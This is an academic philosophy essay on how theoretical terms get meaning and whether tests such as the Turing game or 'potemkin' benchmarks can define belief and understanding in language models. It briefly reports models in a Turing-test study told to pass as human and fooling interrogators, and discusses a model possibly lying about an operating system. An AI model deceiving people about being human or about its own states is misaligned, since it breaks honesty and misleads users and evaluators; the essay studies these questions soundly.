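Words like "electron" and "force" need more than a list of tests to give them meaning. Friedman, in *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism*, traces Carnap's answer, partial interpretation, to a 1939 monograph. On this view, a theory begins as a set of laws that relate its terms to one another, such as the law that force equals mass times acceleration. Carnap described this system as floating in the air until it is "anchored at the solid ground of the observable facts". Correspondence rules anchor it by linking some of its terms to observations. For example, one rule might be that if one body is observably heavier than another,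 it has the greater mass. Nobody can compare the weights of two electrons by hand, but the laws connect an electron's mass to things people can observe.

The interpretation is partial because the laws and rules narrow down what a term could refer to but don't settle every question about it. Pauli thought the neutrino was about as heavy as an electron and was already inside the nucleus before the decay. Fermi left the second idea out of his theory, and later experiments showed that the neutrino has less than a millionth of the electron's mass. Physicists could make these corrections and still be referring to the same particle, because "neutrino" had never been short for a complete description.

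Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, gave a more general account. He called the set of sentences that link a theory to observation an "interpretative system", and did not require it to contain a separate rule for each term. One of his examples was white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and burns the skin. None of these signs proves that a sample is phosphorus, because the theory allows that other substances might have them too. But a chemist who finds several of them together has good reason to think the sample is phosphorus, and can then predict that it will catch fire at about 30°C.

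Hempel used this example to argue against the suggestion that scientists could drop theoretical terms and state only the links between observations. Without the idea that a single substance accounts for the smell, the solubility and the burns, the chemist would have much less reason to expect the fire.

### A difference to some prediction

If a word could get its meaning just by appearing in a theory, anyone could give a meaningless word meaning by adding a sentence that contains it. In *The Methodological Character of Theoretical Concepts* (1956), Carnap tried to rule this out. Roughly, he counts a theoretical term as significant if some sentence containing it makes a difference to an observable prediction. The prediction can also draw on the theory's laws, the correspondence rules and other sentences whose terms have already passed the test.

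For the neutrino, the sentence could be "Neutrinos from the reactor are passing through the tank." Combined with Fermi's theory and the rules about gamma rays and detectors, it predicts about three paired signals an hour. Without that sentence, the rest of the theory gives no reason to expect them, so "neutrino" passes.

"Absolute velocity", meaning velocity through Newton's absolute space, is not meaningful by this standard if Newton's laws of motion are the whole theory. Those laws give the same predictions whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or drifting through it at a steady thousand kilometres per second. The term appears in the theory, but claims about how fast the solar system is drifting don't change what anyone should expect to see. The argument from temperature and neutrinos therefore doesn't apply to terms like this.

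Whether a term like "absolute velocity" affects predictions can change when the theory does. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether. If the ether was at rest in absolute space, the earth's velocity through it was the earth's absolute velocity, and it should have affected how fast light seemed to travel in different directions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect and found nothing close to the expected difference.

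Carnap's test is too easy to pass. Lutz (2017), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, calls it "almost trivial" and argues that it has no clear relation to whether whole sentences have empirical significance. For example, someone could add a law that if the Absolute is at peace, it will rain in Vienna tomorrow. "The Absolute is at peace" would then affect a prediction about the weather, although nobody would have learned anything about what the Absolute is.

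Lutz is more positive about Carnap's criteria for sentences, such as whether evidence could confirm or refute them. These criteria seem a better test of meaningfulness, because they focus on a particular claim and the evidence for it. We can then ask someone who invents the law about Vienna why the weather should be evidence about the Absolute. Physicists could answer the corresponding question about the neutrino, because evidence from many other experiments supported conservation of energy and Fermi's theory.

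### Carnap on belief

Carnap applied these ideas to psychology as well as physics, and he came to regard "belief" as a theoretical term. Ambrus (2023) traces this change in *Carnap fizikalista hit-elméletei* ("Carnap's physicalist theories of belief"). In 1932 Carnap held that a statement such as "Mr A is excited" is equivalent to a statement about Mr A's bodily state and how he would react to certain stimuli. By 1938 he had rejected this kind of equivalence. He wrote that an angry organism's movements are symptoms of its anger and not the anger itself, because the anger can occur without them.

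In 1947 Carnap proposed an analysis of belief that still relied heavily on what people say. Roughly, John believes something if he is disposed to assent to some sentence that expresses it in a language he understands. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected that this requires an account of what the words in John's language mean, and that Carnap could not give one without mentioning belief again.

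In Chisholm's example, a German speaker named Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes when someone asks "Hund?" ("dog"). If the meaning of "Hund" for Karl depends on what he is willing to call a "Hund", it seems to include the fox. Saying that Karl uses the word for whatever he *believes* to be a dog would avoid this problem, but it relies on belief, which the analysis was supposed to explain in terms of observable responses.

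Carnap conceded in 1955 that observable responses are not enough to identify a belief, and that other internal states must also be considered. This largely fit his 1954 view that belief should be treated as a theoretical construct, since theoretical terms normally depend on one another in this way. Measuring force, for example, requires laws that involve other quantities, but physicists do not conclude that "force" is meaningless.

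In the section of his 1956 paper on psychological concepts, Carnap wrote that correspondence rules in psychology would often have to be statistical. A rule might state, for example, that if a system is in a certain theoretical state, a certain observable event will occur with probability 0.8. He also distinguished theoretical terms from pure dispositions like solubility. If a lump of something does not dissolve in water, that one test shows that it is not soluble. But a single result rarely settles whether a theoretical term applies. If someone with a fever scores low on an intelligence test, a psychologist can reasonably give more weight to other evidence.

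Others shared this view. The paper's editors, Feigl and Scriven (1956), wrote in *The Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis* that the staff of their research centre in Minnesota almost unanimously held that theoretical concepts get their meaning from their place in a "nomological net" of laws. They also rejected the forms of operationism that reduce such concepts to observations.

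Ambrus points out that for "belief" to be a theoretical term in Carnap's sense, psychology must have a scientific theory with laws about belief. Everyday generalisations about how people act on their beliefs and goals might serve as those laws, but philosophers disagree about whether they are scientific laws. Carnap's later writings on theoretical terms discuss only physics, so it is unclear exactly what he thought about the status of beliefs.

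### Meaningful words for things that do not exist

The argument from ideal limits and undetected entities is about meaning, and a word can be meaningful even if it refers to nothing. "Caloric", for example, named a weightless fluid that was supposed to make things hot and flow from hotter bodies to colder ones. Scientists used the idea to explain why heated things expand and how heat spreads. Carnot relied on it in his 1824 work on engines, and Kelvin still accepted it when he first proposed an absolute temperature scale in 1848.

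Caloric was supposed to be impossible to create or destroy. In the 1840s James Joule showed that stirring water warms it, and that the same amount of work always produces the same amount of heat. This could count as evidence against caloric only because the word had a definite enough meaning for the theory to conflict with the result. The same is true of the ether and the experiment of 1887.

These failures are awkward for the simplest versions of partial interpretation. If a term refers to whatever makes the laws of its theory true, and nothing makes all of them true, the term would seem to have no interpretation. But we understand what "caloric" was supposed to be, and we also understand the terms of classical mechanics, whose laws are not exactly true. In its entry on theoretical terms, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Holger Andreas, who suggests interpreting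 the terms so that as much of the theory as possible comes out true. (David Lewis's definitions, which are important for the functional account of belief, handle failure differently by allowing a defined term to refer to nothing.)

A related problem is how to tell a term that refers to nothing from one that refers to something its inventor partly misdescribed. Nothing fits everything Pauli wrote about his particle in 1930. Stathis Psillos proposed that a term refers to whatever fits the core of its description, especially the part about what the thing causes. A neutral particle does carry off the missing energy in beta decay, so Pauli was right about the core and his term refers to that particle. "Caloric" refers to nothing because no fluid does what caloric was supposed to do. The proposal seems to give the right answer in both cases, but the core is easier to identify after the experiments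 than before, and according to the encyclopedia, Psillos does not explain how to identify it.

### The verificationist reply

Verificationists hold that a statement about the world is meaningful only if experience could show whether it is true. Hempel's *Empiricist criteria of cognitive significance* states a version of this requirement, that such a statement be "capable, at least potentially, of test by experiential evidence". A verificationist can accept the examples of temperature and neutrinos and reply that both support the requirement. Gas thermometers provide evidence about absolute temperature, and Cowan and Reines eventually detected the neutrino. On this view, the examples show only that a test can be indirect or delayed.

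Much of this reply is correct, but it gives up the operationalist's claim. The argument was against requiring a procedure that *defines* a term. It does not dispute that some possible evidence should bear on statements that use the term. Hempel's requirement is also weaker than verification, if verification means conclusive proof. Carnap wrote in 1936 that "we can only confirm a sentence more and more", since later observations might always count against it.

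Cowan and Reines confirmed Pauli's 1930 proposal that neutrinos exist by detecting paired signals in a tank of water and cadmium. Pauli had no idea that anyone would look for such signals, because the theory that predicted them did not yet exist. If the meaning of a statement were the method of testing it, as a stricter verificationist could insist, Cowan and Reines would have been testing a different statement from Pauli's, and their result could not have shown that he was right.

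The verificationist might answer that a statement is meaningful if a test of it is possible in principle, even if nobody has thought of the test yet. But scientists need theories to work out which tests are possible in principle. They also rarely test a statement in isolation. When the energy went missing in beta decay, physicists could not decide from the measurements alone whether to give up conservation of energy, as Bohr was willing to do, or to add a particle, as Pauli suggested. They had to consider what else each proposal implied. A physicist in 1931 could have explained why a sharp upper limit on the electrons' energies would favour Pauli's proposal without knowing any way to detect a neutrino.

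## Can a behavioural test define understanding?

Physicists did not need a test to define "neutrino" because Fermi's theory described what neutrinos do. No theory of understanding is nearly as precise, so there may be more reason to define "understanding" by a test.

People already judge one another's understanding by behaviour. A teacher checks whether a student understands fractions by setting problems, without examining the student's brain. It seems fair to hold a machine to the same standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. If "understands" meant passing an agreed test, researchers might settle this disagreement by running the test.

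### Turing's game

Alan Turing made the best-known proposal of this kind in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In what became the standard version, the interrogator questions a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person.

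Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", partly because "thinking" is so hard to define, as *Understanding Is a Process* (2022) notes. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which resembles Bridgman's verdict on absolute time. But he also allowed that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still play the game badly, because its thinking was so unlike a person's. That would be a contradiction if "thinks" meant "plays the game well". In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that he did not want to define thinking.

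Turing still needed a reason to think the new question was related to the old one. He found it in the oral examination, which he said people use to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why it compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The writer answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Such a good answer is *evidence* that the writer understands the line. Turing seems to have thought of success in his game the same way, as evidence so strong that it would be unreasonable to demand more.

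### Language models play the game

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. A score of 50% means interrogators chose the AI as often as the person.

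Two of the systems, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. The minimal prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. They later ran 15-minute games with 205 more people from Prolific, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

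| How often interrogators chose the AI as the human | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
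| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that three language models passed the test. When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than the real people it played against. In their view, the test measures humanlikeness, or how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and they do not conclude that the models think or understand. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a player not knowing something. In UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

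If passing the game defined understanding, these results would have consequences that are hard to accept. GPT-4.5 scored 36% overall with the minimal prompt and 73% with the persona prompt, so an instruction to use slang would have given it understanding. ELIZA scored 23% overall and GPT-4o scored 21%, so ELIZA would have at least as good a claim to understanding as GPT-4o.

A defender could reply that a system only has to show that it *can* pass under suitable instructions. Jones and Bergen similarly note that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any might fail just by admitting that it is an AI. This is reasonable, but it defines understanding by an ability instead of a result, and a single result can only be evidence of an ability. The verdict also still depends on the interrogators. If people learn what to look for, a model that passes today could fail in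 five years without having changed.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even the ability to pass the test is not enough. Suppose the test lasts an hour. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so programmers could in principle list them all and keep the ones in which the second party's replies make sense. A machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and returns the next line. After the interrogator's second message, it finds one that begins with all three messages so far, and so on.

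This machine would do well in every possible conversation with the interrogator, including those that never take place. It works like the LOOK-UP system for falling objects, but on an enormous scale. Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. In the 15-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages, 11 of them from the interrogator. If an interrogator had only a million messages to choose from at each turn, the machine would need about 10⁶⁶ stored replies for the last turn alone, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the earth.

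This shows that no real system passes by Block's method. Language models contain far too few numbers to store such a list, so his argument gives us no reason to deny that they understand anything. But the definition is still open to his objection. If "understands" means "can pass", then Block's machine would understand if it existed, and someone who finds that absurd can still object even though the machine can't exist. Physicists use Kelvin's reversible engine to work out what "temperature" means, and that can't exist either. The reply to Block also relies on the inference that a system that passes with so little storage must be working out its answers in some other way, which treats passing as evidence of what goes on inside.

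Another reply is that a richer test would exclude the machine. Examiners could run the test for a week, or give the machine a camera and a robot body. Either change would defeat a particular list, but a longer list would pass any finite test whose inputs differ in only finitely many ways. A test with no time limit would defeat every list, but nobody could finish giving it, and no human would live long enough to pass it.

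Examiners could instead add a rule that replies must not come from a stored list. That would work, but to enforce it they would have to find out how the machine produces its replies, so the definition would no longer be purely behavioural. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that causes it.

An operationalist could accept without contradiction that Block's machine understands. But they would have to give up the distinction between understanding a subject and having learnt it parrot fashion, and that distinction was Turing's reason for taking oral examinations seriously.

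### Why a few questions are enough for people

Real examiners have a milder version of the same problem. They can ask only a few questions, so they have to assume that a student who answers them well could have answered many others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) explains why this assumption usually works for people but might fail for language models.

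In one definition, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. Only one interpretation, f*, is correct, and understanding the concept means having f = f*.

Nobody can test a student on every possible poem, but this isn't necessary if people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Suppose everyone believes one of three things: that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables (the correct rule here), that it has lines of five, eight and five, or that it can be any three-line poem. An examiner could then show a student a single poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables, and only a student who knew the correct rule would reject it.

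Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set of questions that works in this way a *keystone*. If a person's interpretation belongs to F_h, the set of interpretations that humans have, then answering every keystone question correctly guarantees that f = f*. But a language model might have an interpretation that no human has. It might correctly reject the five-eight-five poem but also wrongly reject every haiku about winter. Such a model answers every keystone question correctly and still has the concept wrong. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that were supposedly all façade, and each text that the model gets wrong a *potemkin*.

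This definition of understanding is behavioural, since it depends only on which texts a system accepts. But it isn't operational, because no examiner can carry out the full test. An exam is evidence about f, and the strength of that evidence depends on a separate claim about how a system is likely to go wrong. Block's machine would also satisfy the definition if its list covered every text in X.

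### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone, on the assumption that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For those concepts, the models then had to do three things:

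- Classify examples, by deciding whether each was a true instance of the concept. They were wrong about 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- Generate an example that met certain constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy. They failed 40% of the time.
- Edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section. They failed 40% of the time here too.

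Mancoridis and colleagues double the first figure so that guessing scores 1, and report the result as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. Results varied widely between models. On the generation task, Claude 3.5 failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it, and then correctly judged that its lines did not rhyme.

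*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique posted on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. It also points out that the experiment had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone that also required correct answers to some classification questions, and found that it predicted success on further questions only slightly better. They also give examples of mistakes that they say a person who understood the concept would not make. Neither the stricter keystone nor the examples show how often people who can define these concepts would fail the same tasks, so showing that the pattern is not human takes more evidence than showing that the models made many mistakes.

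Some of those mistakes may have causes other than misunderstanding. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion, and say that the way a model receives text is one of the things that can interfere with performance. A model that receives fragments of words as numbers might know what a rhyme scheme is but be bad at telling which words sound alike. The way a model receives text could not easily explain the errors in game theory.

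A deeper problem is that the definition of a potemkin depends on the pattern of human errors. The model that rejects winter haiku has potemkin understanding, while a person who thinks haiku have five, eight and five syllables does not, even though that person gets every real haiku wrong. If psychologists then found some people who also reject winter haiku, the examiner would need a new keystone, and the model's mistake would become an ordinary misunderstanding without any change in the model. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of "anthropocentric bias", which includes dismissing a machine's capacity because the machine doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way. The label "potemkin" invites this bias, but the failure rates don't depend on the label, because f* is the same for people and machines.

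The experiment tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on later ones, so its rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. Results on a related weakness suggest the rates may have fallen. According to van Duijn and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Later models trained to reason step by step did much better, although their accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was.

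### When two tests disagree

A behavioural definition of understanding would help people agree on results and repeat the work, but researchers can get both benefits by describing the test and reporting the score, without claiming that the test is what "understanding" means. People who will never agree about machine minds can accept that interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a person in 73% of games. Other researchers can also repeat the work. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and released their transcripts, and Mancoridis and colleagues published their questions and labels.

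Defining understanding as passing a particular test causes trouble when a new test gives a different answer. If "understands a concept" meant "can define it", the models' failures to use the concepts would have no bearing on whether they understood them. Gillies objects to operationalism on the grounds that if a test defines a concept, no evidence could show that the test measures it incorrectly.

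Even within a single paper, two tests can rank models in opposite orders, as Mancoridis and colleagues' other two tests did. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself about 30% of the time and Gemini 2.0 about 5%. In the other, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and marked its own answers. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then failed to agree with its own answer. Claude's marking conflicted with the expected result 18% of the time and Gemini's 43%.

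A strict operationalist could say the two tests measure two kinds of understanding, like the two kinds of hunger in Tolman's rats. Researchers who treat both results as evidence can ask why they differ. The second test also required models to write slightly wrong answers on purpose, to check that they did not mark everything as correct. Gemini may have been bad at writing wrong answers, which would make its score weaker evidence of whether it understood the subject. People who know the subject could check this by marking the same answers.

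## Can belief and understanding be defined by what they do?

If no test defines "believes" or "understands", the people who use these words still need to explain what the words mean. Carnap answered that such words get their meaning from a theory, but this left the meaning partly open. The functional account is more exact because it identifies a mental state by its typical causes and effects. The philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis worked out how to turn such a description into a definition.

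### Taking the word out of the theory

Ramsey supplied the first part of the method in 1929, and Lewis completed it in 1970. In 1972 Lewis illustrated it with a story in which a detective tells a household that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each did. The listeners understand "X" before they know who X is, because it means whoever did the things in X's part of the story.

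For "believes it will rain", the method has four steps:

1. Write down a theory that uses the words. For example: dark clouds or a forecast of rain typically cause a person to believe it will rain. A recent soaking typically causes a person to want to stay dry. The belief and the desire together typically cause the person to take an umbrella.
2. Replace the psychological words with variables. Dark clouds or a forecast of rain typically cause state x. A recent soaking typically causes state y. Together, x and y typically cause the person to take an umbrella.
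3. Say that something fills these roles. In symbols, this is ∃x ∃y T(x, y), where ∃ means "there is" and T(x, y) is the description in step 2.
4. Define the words by the roles. If exactly one pair of states fits the description, believing it will rain is the x in that pair and wanting to stay dry is the y.

Philosophers call the sentence in step 3 the theory's Ramsey sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it has the same observable consequences as the original theory, so it still implies everything the theory did about clouds, soakings and umbrellas.

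The method also avoids the circularity that Chisholm found in Carnap's analysis of belief. A definition of the belief has to mention the desire, because someone who expects rain but enjoys getting wet may leave the umbrella at home. A definition of the desire has to mention the belief for the same reason. Lewis defines both at once, using only words that people already understand, such as "cloud", "umbrella" and "cause".

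Lewis held that if no states fit the description, or if several pairs do, the defined words refer to nothing. More than one pair fits the short theory above, because believing that the streets will be wet also results from dark clouds and leads people to take umbrellas. A longer theory could separate the two beliefs by adding that a passing street-cleaning lorry typically causes only the belief about the streets. Lewis suggested building the full theory from the commonplaces everyone knows about mental states, and he allowed a state to qualify if most of them were true of it.

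A human brain and a computer might also have different states that fill the same role. Lewis dealt with this by applying the definition to one kind of creature at a time, so the same belief can be one state in people and another in Martians.

A woman who sees the clouds and believes it will rain may still go out without an umbrella, because she has lost hers or doesn't mind the rain. The word "typically" allows for such cases. Whether she takes an umbrella is therefore not a test of her belief, but someone who wants to know what she believes can look at what else she does.

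### The model's belief about Windows

The same steps work for the claim that the coding model believes its script file will run on Windows. The theory, with the variables already in place, might be:

- Signs of Windows in the prompt, such as a path that begins with C:, typically cause state x.
- A request for help with a script typically causes state y.
- Together, x and y typically cause the model to write Windows commands.
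- When someone asks which system the file will run on, x typically causes the answer "Windows".
- Clear evidence that the computer runs Linux typically ends x.

The Ramsey sentence is that there are states x and y that fit this whole description. If the model is in the state that fits as x, it believes that the file will run on Windows. The state that fits as y is its goal of producing a working script.

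This definition is precise enough that the claim could turn out to be false, because a single state has to respond to the signs, help produce the commands and determine the answer. If one state caused the backslashes and an unrelated one caused the answer, no state could be x, and the programmer's remark would be wrong even though it was natural to say. The definition also lets researchers use any method to look for the state.

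### A description that is too easy to satisfy

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we can learn only about the structure of the physical world from science, and later philosophers applied his objection to Ramsey sentences. Suppose someone says that some relation holds between Ann and Bob and between Bob and Carol, but not which relation. In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so the list "Ann and Bob, Bob and Carol" is enough to make the statement true, and we can't learn from the statement how the three people are connected.

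A careless definition of belief has the same fault. Suppose the theory is only that the model is in state x whenever the prompt contains a sign of Windows, and that it writes Windows commands whenever it is in state x. If the model writes Windows commands after every such sign, we can let x be the property of having received one of those prompts. Both parts of the theory are then true, no matter how the model works. The Ramsey sentence would describe only a pattern in the prompts and scripts, and the claim that the model has a belief would add nothing to that description.

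Part of the repair is to keep the word "cause". This rules out receiving a prompt with a sign of Windows as the state that such signs cause, because receiving the prompt does not cause itself. But it doesn't rule out every artificial candidate. One set of numbers inside the model might respond to "C:", another to ".exe" and a third to the word "Windows", each with a separate effect on the script. Someone could define x as "the first set is active, or the second, or the third", and this invented state would fit the causal description fairly well.

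The usual repair therefore also limits what the variables can stand for. In 1984, Lewis proposed limiting them to natural properties, meaning properties that mark real similarities between things, such as having a certain electric charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that without some such limit, a related argument by Hilary Putnam remains a severe problem for Lewis's definitions.

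This works better in physics than in AI, because nobody has a list of the natural properties of a language model. A practical substitute is to test whether a candidate state does the same job in cases that researchers did not use to identify it. If they identify x from "C:" and ".exe", and it also activates when a user mentions a Windows error message, it is probably more than a list of separate reactions. A similar requirement appears in debates about whether models contain "world models", internal structures that match the structure of some part of the world. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that such matches are trivial to find, so a match counts only if the system's success depends on it.

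### The role of understanding

A functional definition of understanding would start with a theory of what understanding does. For example, someone who understands falling objects has usually studied how things fall. They can usually answer new questions, adjust their answers when conditions change, notice wrong answers and explain why the right ones are right.

EQUATION and LOOK-UP are the two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. Changing the value for gravity in EQUATION's formula to about 1.6, the figure for the moon, changes every answer at once. The answer for a two-second fall, for example, drops from 19.6 metres to 3.2. To make the same change in LOOK-UP, someone would have to replace each entry in its table separately. EQUATION has a single state that fills part of the role, and LOOK-UP doesn't. Neither system fills all of the role, because neither can explain anything.

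Block's machine, which finds every reply in a stored list of conversations, has the same shortcoming as LOOK-UP on a larger scale. Changing one stored reply affects only the conversations that reach it, and nothing in the machine corresponds to understanding a subject. A defender of the functional account can therefore agree with Block that the machine doesn't understand what it is talking about, without requiring anything that only a human could have.

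Someone who thinks that understanding is just accuracy on a set of questions could use that theory in the method, and LOOK-UP would then qualify. The method lets people choose their theory but requires them to state it, so they can argue about whether adjusting to the moon's gravity belongs in a theory of understanding.

### Behaviour, dispositions and representations

People who accept that belief depends on a role still disagree about what the role is and what can fill it.

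Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its actions well enough. Donald Davidson asked in 1973 how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. Lewis replied the next year with a version of the problem in which the interpreter can use all the physical facts about the person. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent.

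This view could explain how a name invented by a language model can refer to something, a problem Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Models sometimes invent a name for a new thing, such as part of a picture they have just drawn with typed characters. If a model only passes on words from human writing, as a library does, it is hard to see how the new name comes to refer to that part of the picture. The problem disappears if the model intends the name to refer to it. Another possible explanation is Jessica Pepp's proposal, mentioned by Millière and Buckner, that a more basic capacity to have an object in mind would be enough.

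Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as someone who believes it typically would. Eric Schwitzgebel's version includes dispositions to speak and act, to draw conclusions, and to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise on learning that the belief is false. He also allows "in-between" cases, where someone has only some of the dispositions. Since nobody knows whether a language model can feel surprise, Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified concept, "belief*", which leaves out only the conscious experiences.

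Representationalists hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents that belief and helps guide its behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view and its rivals to the characters in a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character combined a language model with a written record of its experiences and plans. One started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. An interpretationist can point out that little besides this goal connects the character's many conversations during the day or explains why the party gradually took shape. A representationalist can look in the record for a statement that the character wants to hold a party.

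If a language model has no such record, researchers can examine only its internal activity and its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models have robust internal representations, but that the evidence about their dispositions to act is inconclusive. One reason for doubt is that a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

For many ordinary cases the three views agree. They come apart in cases like these:

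| The coding model… | Interpretationist | Dispositionalist | Representationalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers "Linux" but writes Windows commands | Looks for the beliefs and goals that best explain both | Treats it as an in-between case | Looks for the state that guides the commands |
| behaves normally, but only by finding stored replies | It has beliefs | It has beliefs* | It has no beliefs |
| encodes "Windows" internally, but never uses this | No belief about Windows | No belief* about Windows | No belief, if the state has to guide behaviour |

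The second row assumes an interpretationist who considers only behaviour, as Davidson did. One who follows Lewis could also consider the stored list and reach a different verdict. The first row matters most to a safety evaluator. An in-between verdict would make it hard to accuse the model of lying about the operating system, but a representationalist who found a clear representation of Windows behind the commands would have reason to ask why the model had said "Linux".

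All three views also have to say which system has the belief. A model can be writing for Windows in one conversation and for Linux in another at once, so attributing both beliefs to the model as a whole would make it contradict itself. Simon Goldstein, who has worked with Lederman on interpretationism about language models, proposes in a comment on a blog post by pauldfr that beliefs belong to individual agents, with roughly one agent for each conversation. That seems right for beliefs that come from the prompt, but it fits less well with what a model learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, because every conversation shares it.

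### Generalised attitudes and quasi-beliefs

Philosophers call belief, desire and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as the proposition that it will rain. Chalmers suggests extending the idea to "generalised propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. They also don't have to match familiar categories like belief and desire, or have contents that a sentence could express. He includes a mouse's internal map of its surroundings, for example, because it can be right or wrong about where things are, even though it isn't a sentence.

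He wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving a piece to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log would have to show how concepts are combined as well as which ones are active, since a system with the concepts "kill" and "humans" active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It would also have to separate goals from beliefs, because a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has the goal that they should.

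In the later *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems people chat with as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that this is what interpretationists mean by belief. They offer it as a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers is only stipulating what his new word means. Congdon finds it natural to say, for example, that Claude quasi-believes that animal welfare is important.

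The stipulation lets people with opposite views about machine minds agree that the coding model quasi-believes it is writing for Windows. It also gives the programmer all she needs to fix the script. But it doesn't show that the model lacks real beliefs, and an interpretationist would reply that the prefix "quasi-" adds nothing. Chalmers himself thinks there are several notions close to belief, and that arguments about which one is really belief are at least partly about words.

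The prefix "quasi-" matters more if something important depends on a difference between quasi-belief and belief. Whether a system has quasi-beliefs depends on its behaviour, so Block's machine would have them. A safety evaluator who wants to predict what a model will do in a new situation may need to know more about what produces the behaviour.

### Taking the words literally

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that systems like ChatGPT literally understand questions, know things, have goals and make plans. They see no need to add a prefix to these words, and they reject the suggestion that the words are used loosely, as when someone says at 11:55 that it is noon.

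Their argument starts from the observation that when someone asks Claude for the capital of Spain, Claude understands the question and answers it. They then add connections between mental states and actions. Anything that answers a question typically knows something about the subject, anything that acts typically has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. By following these connections, they get from one observation to a complete set of mental states.

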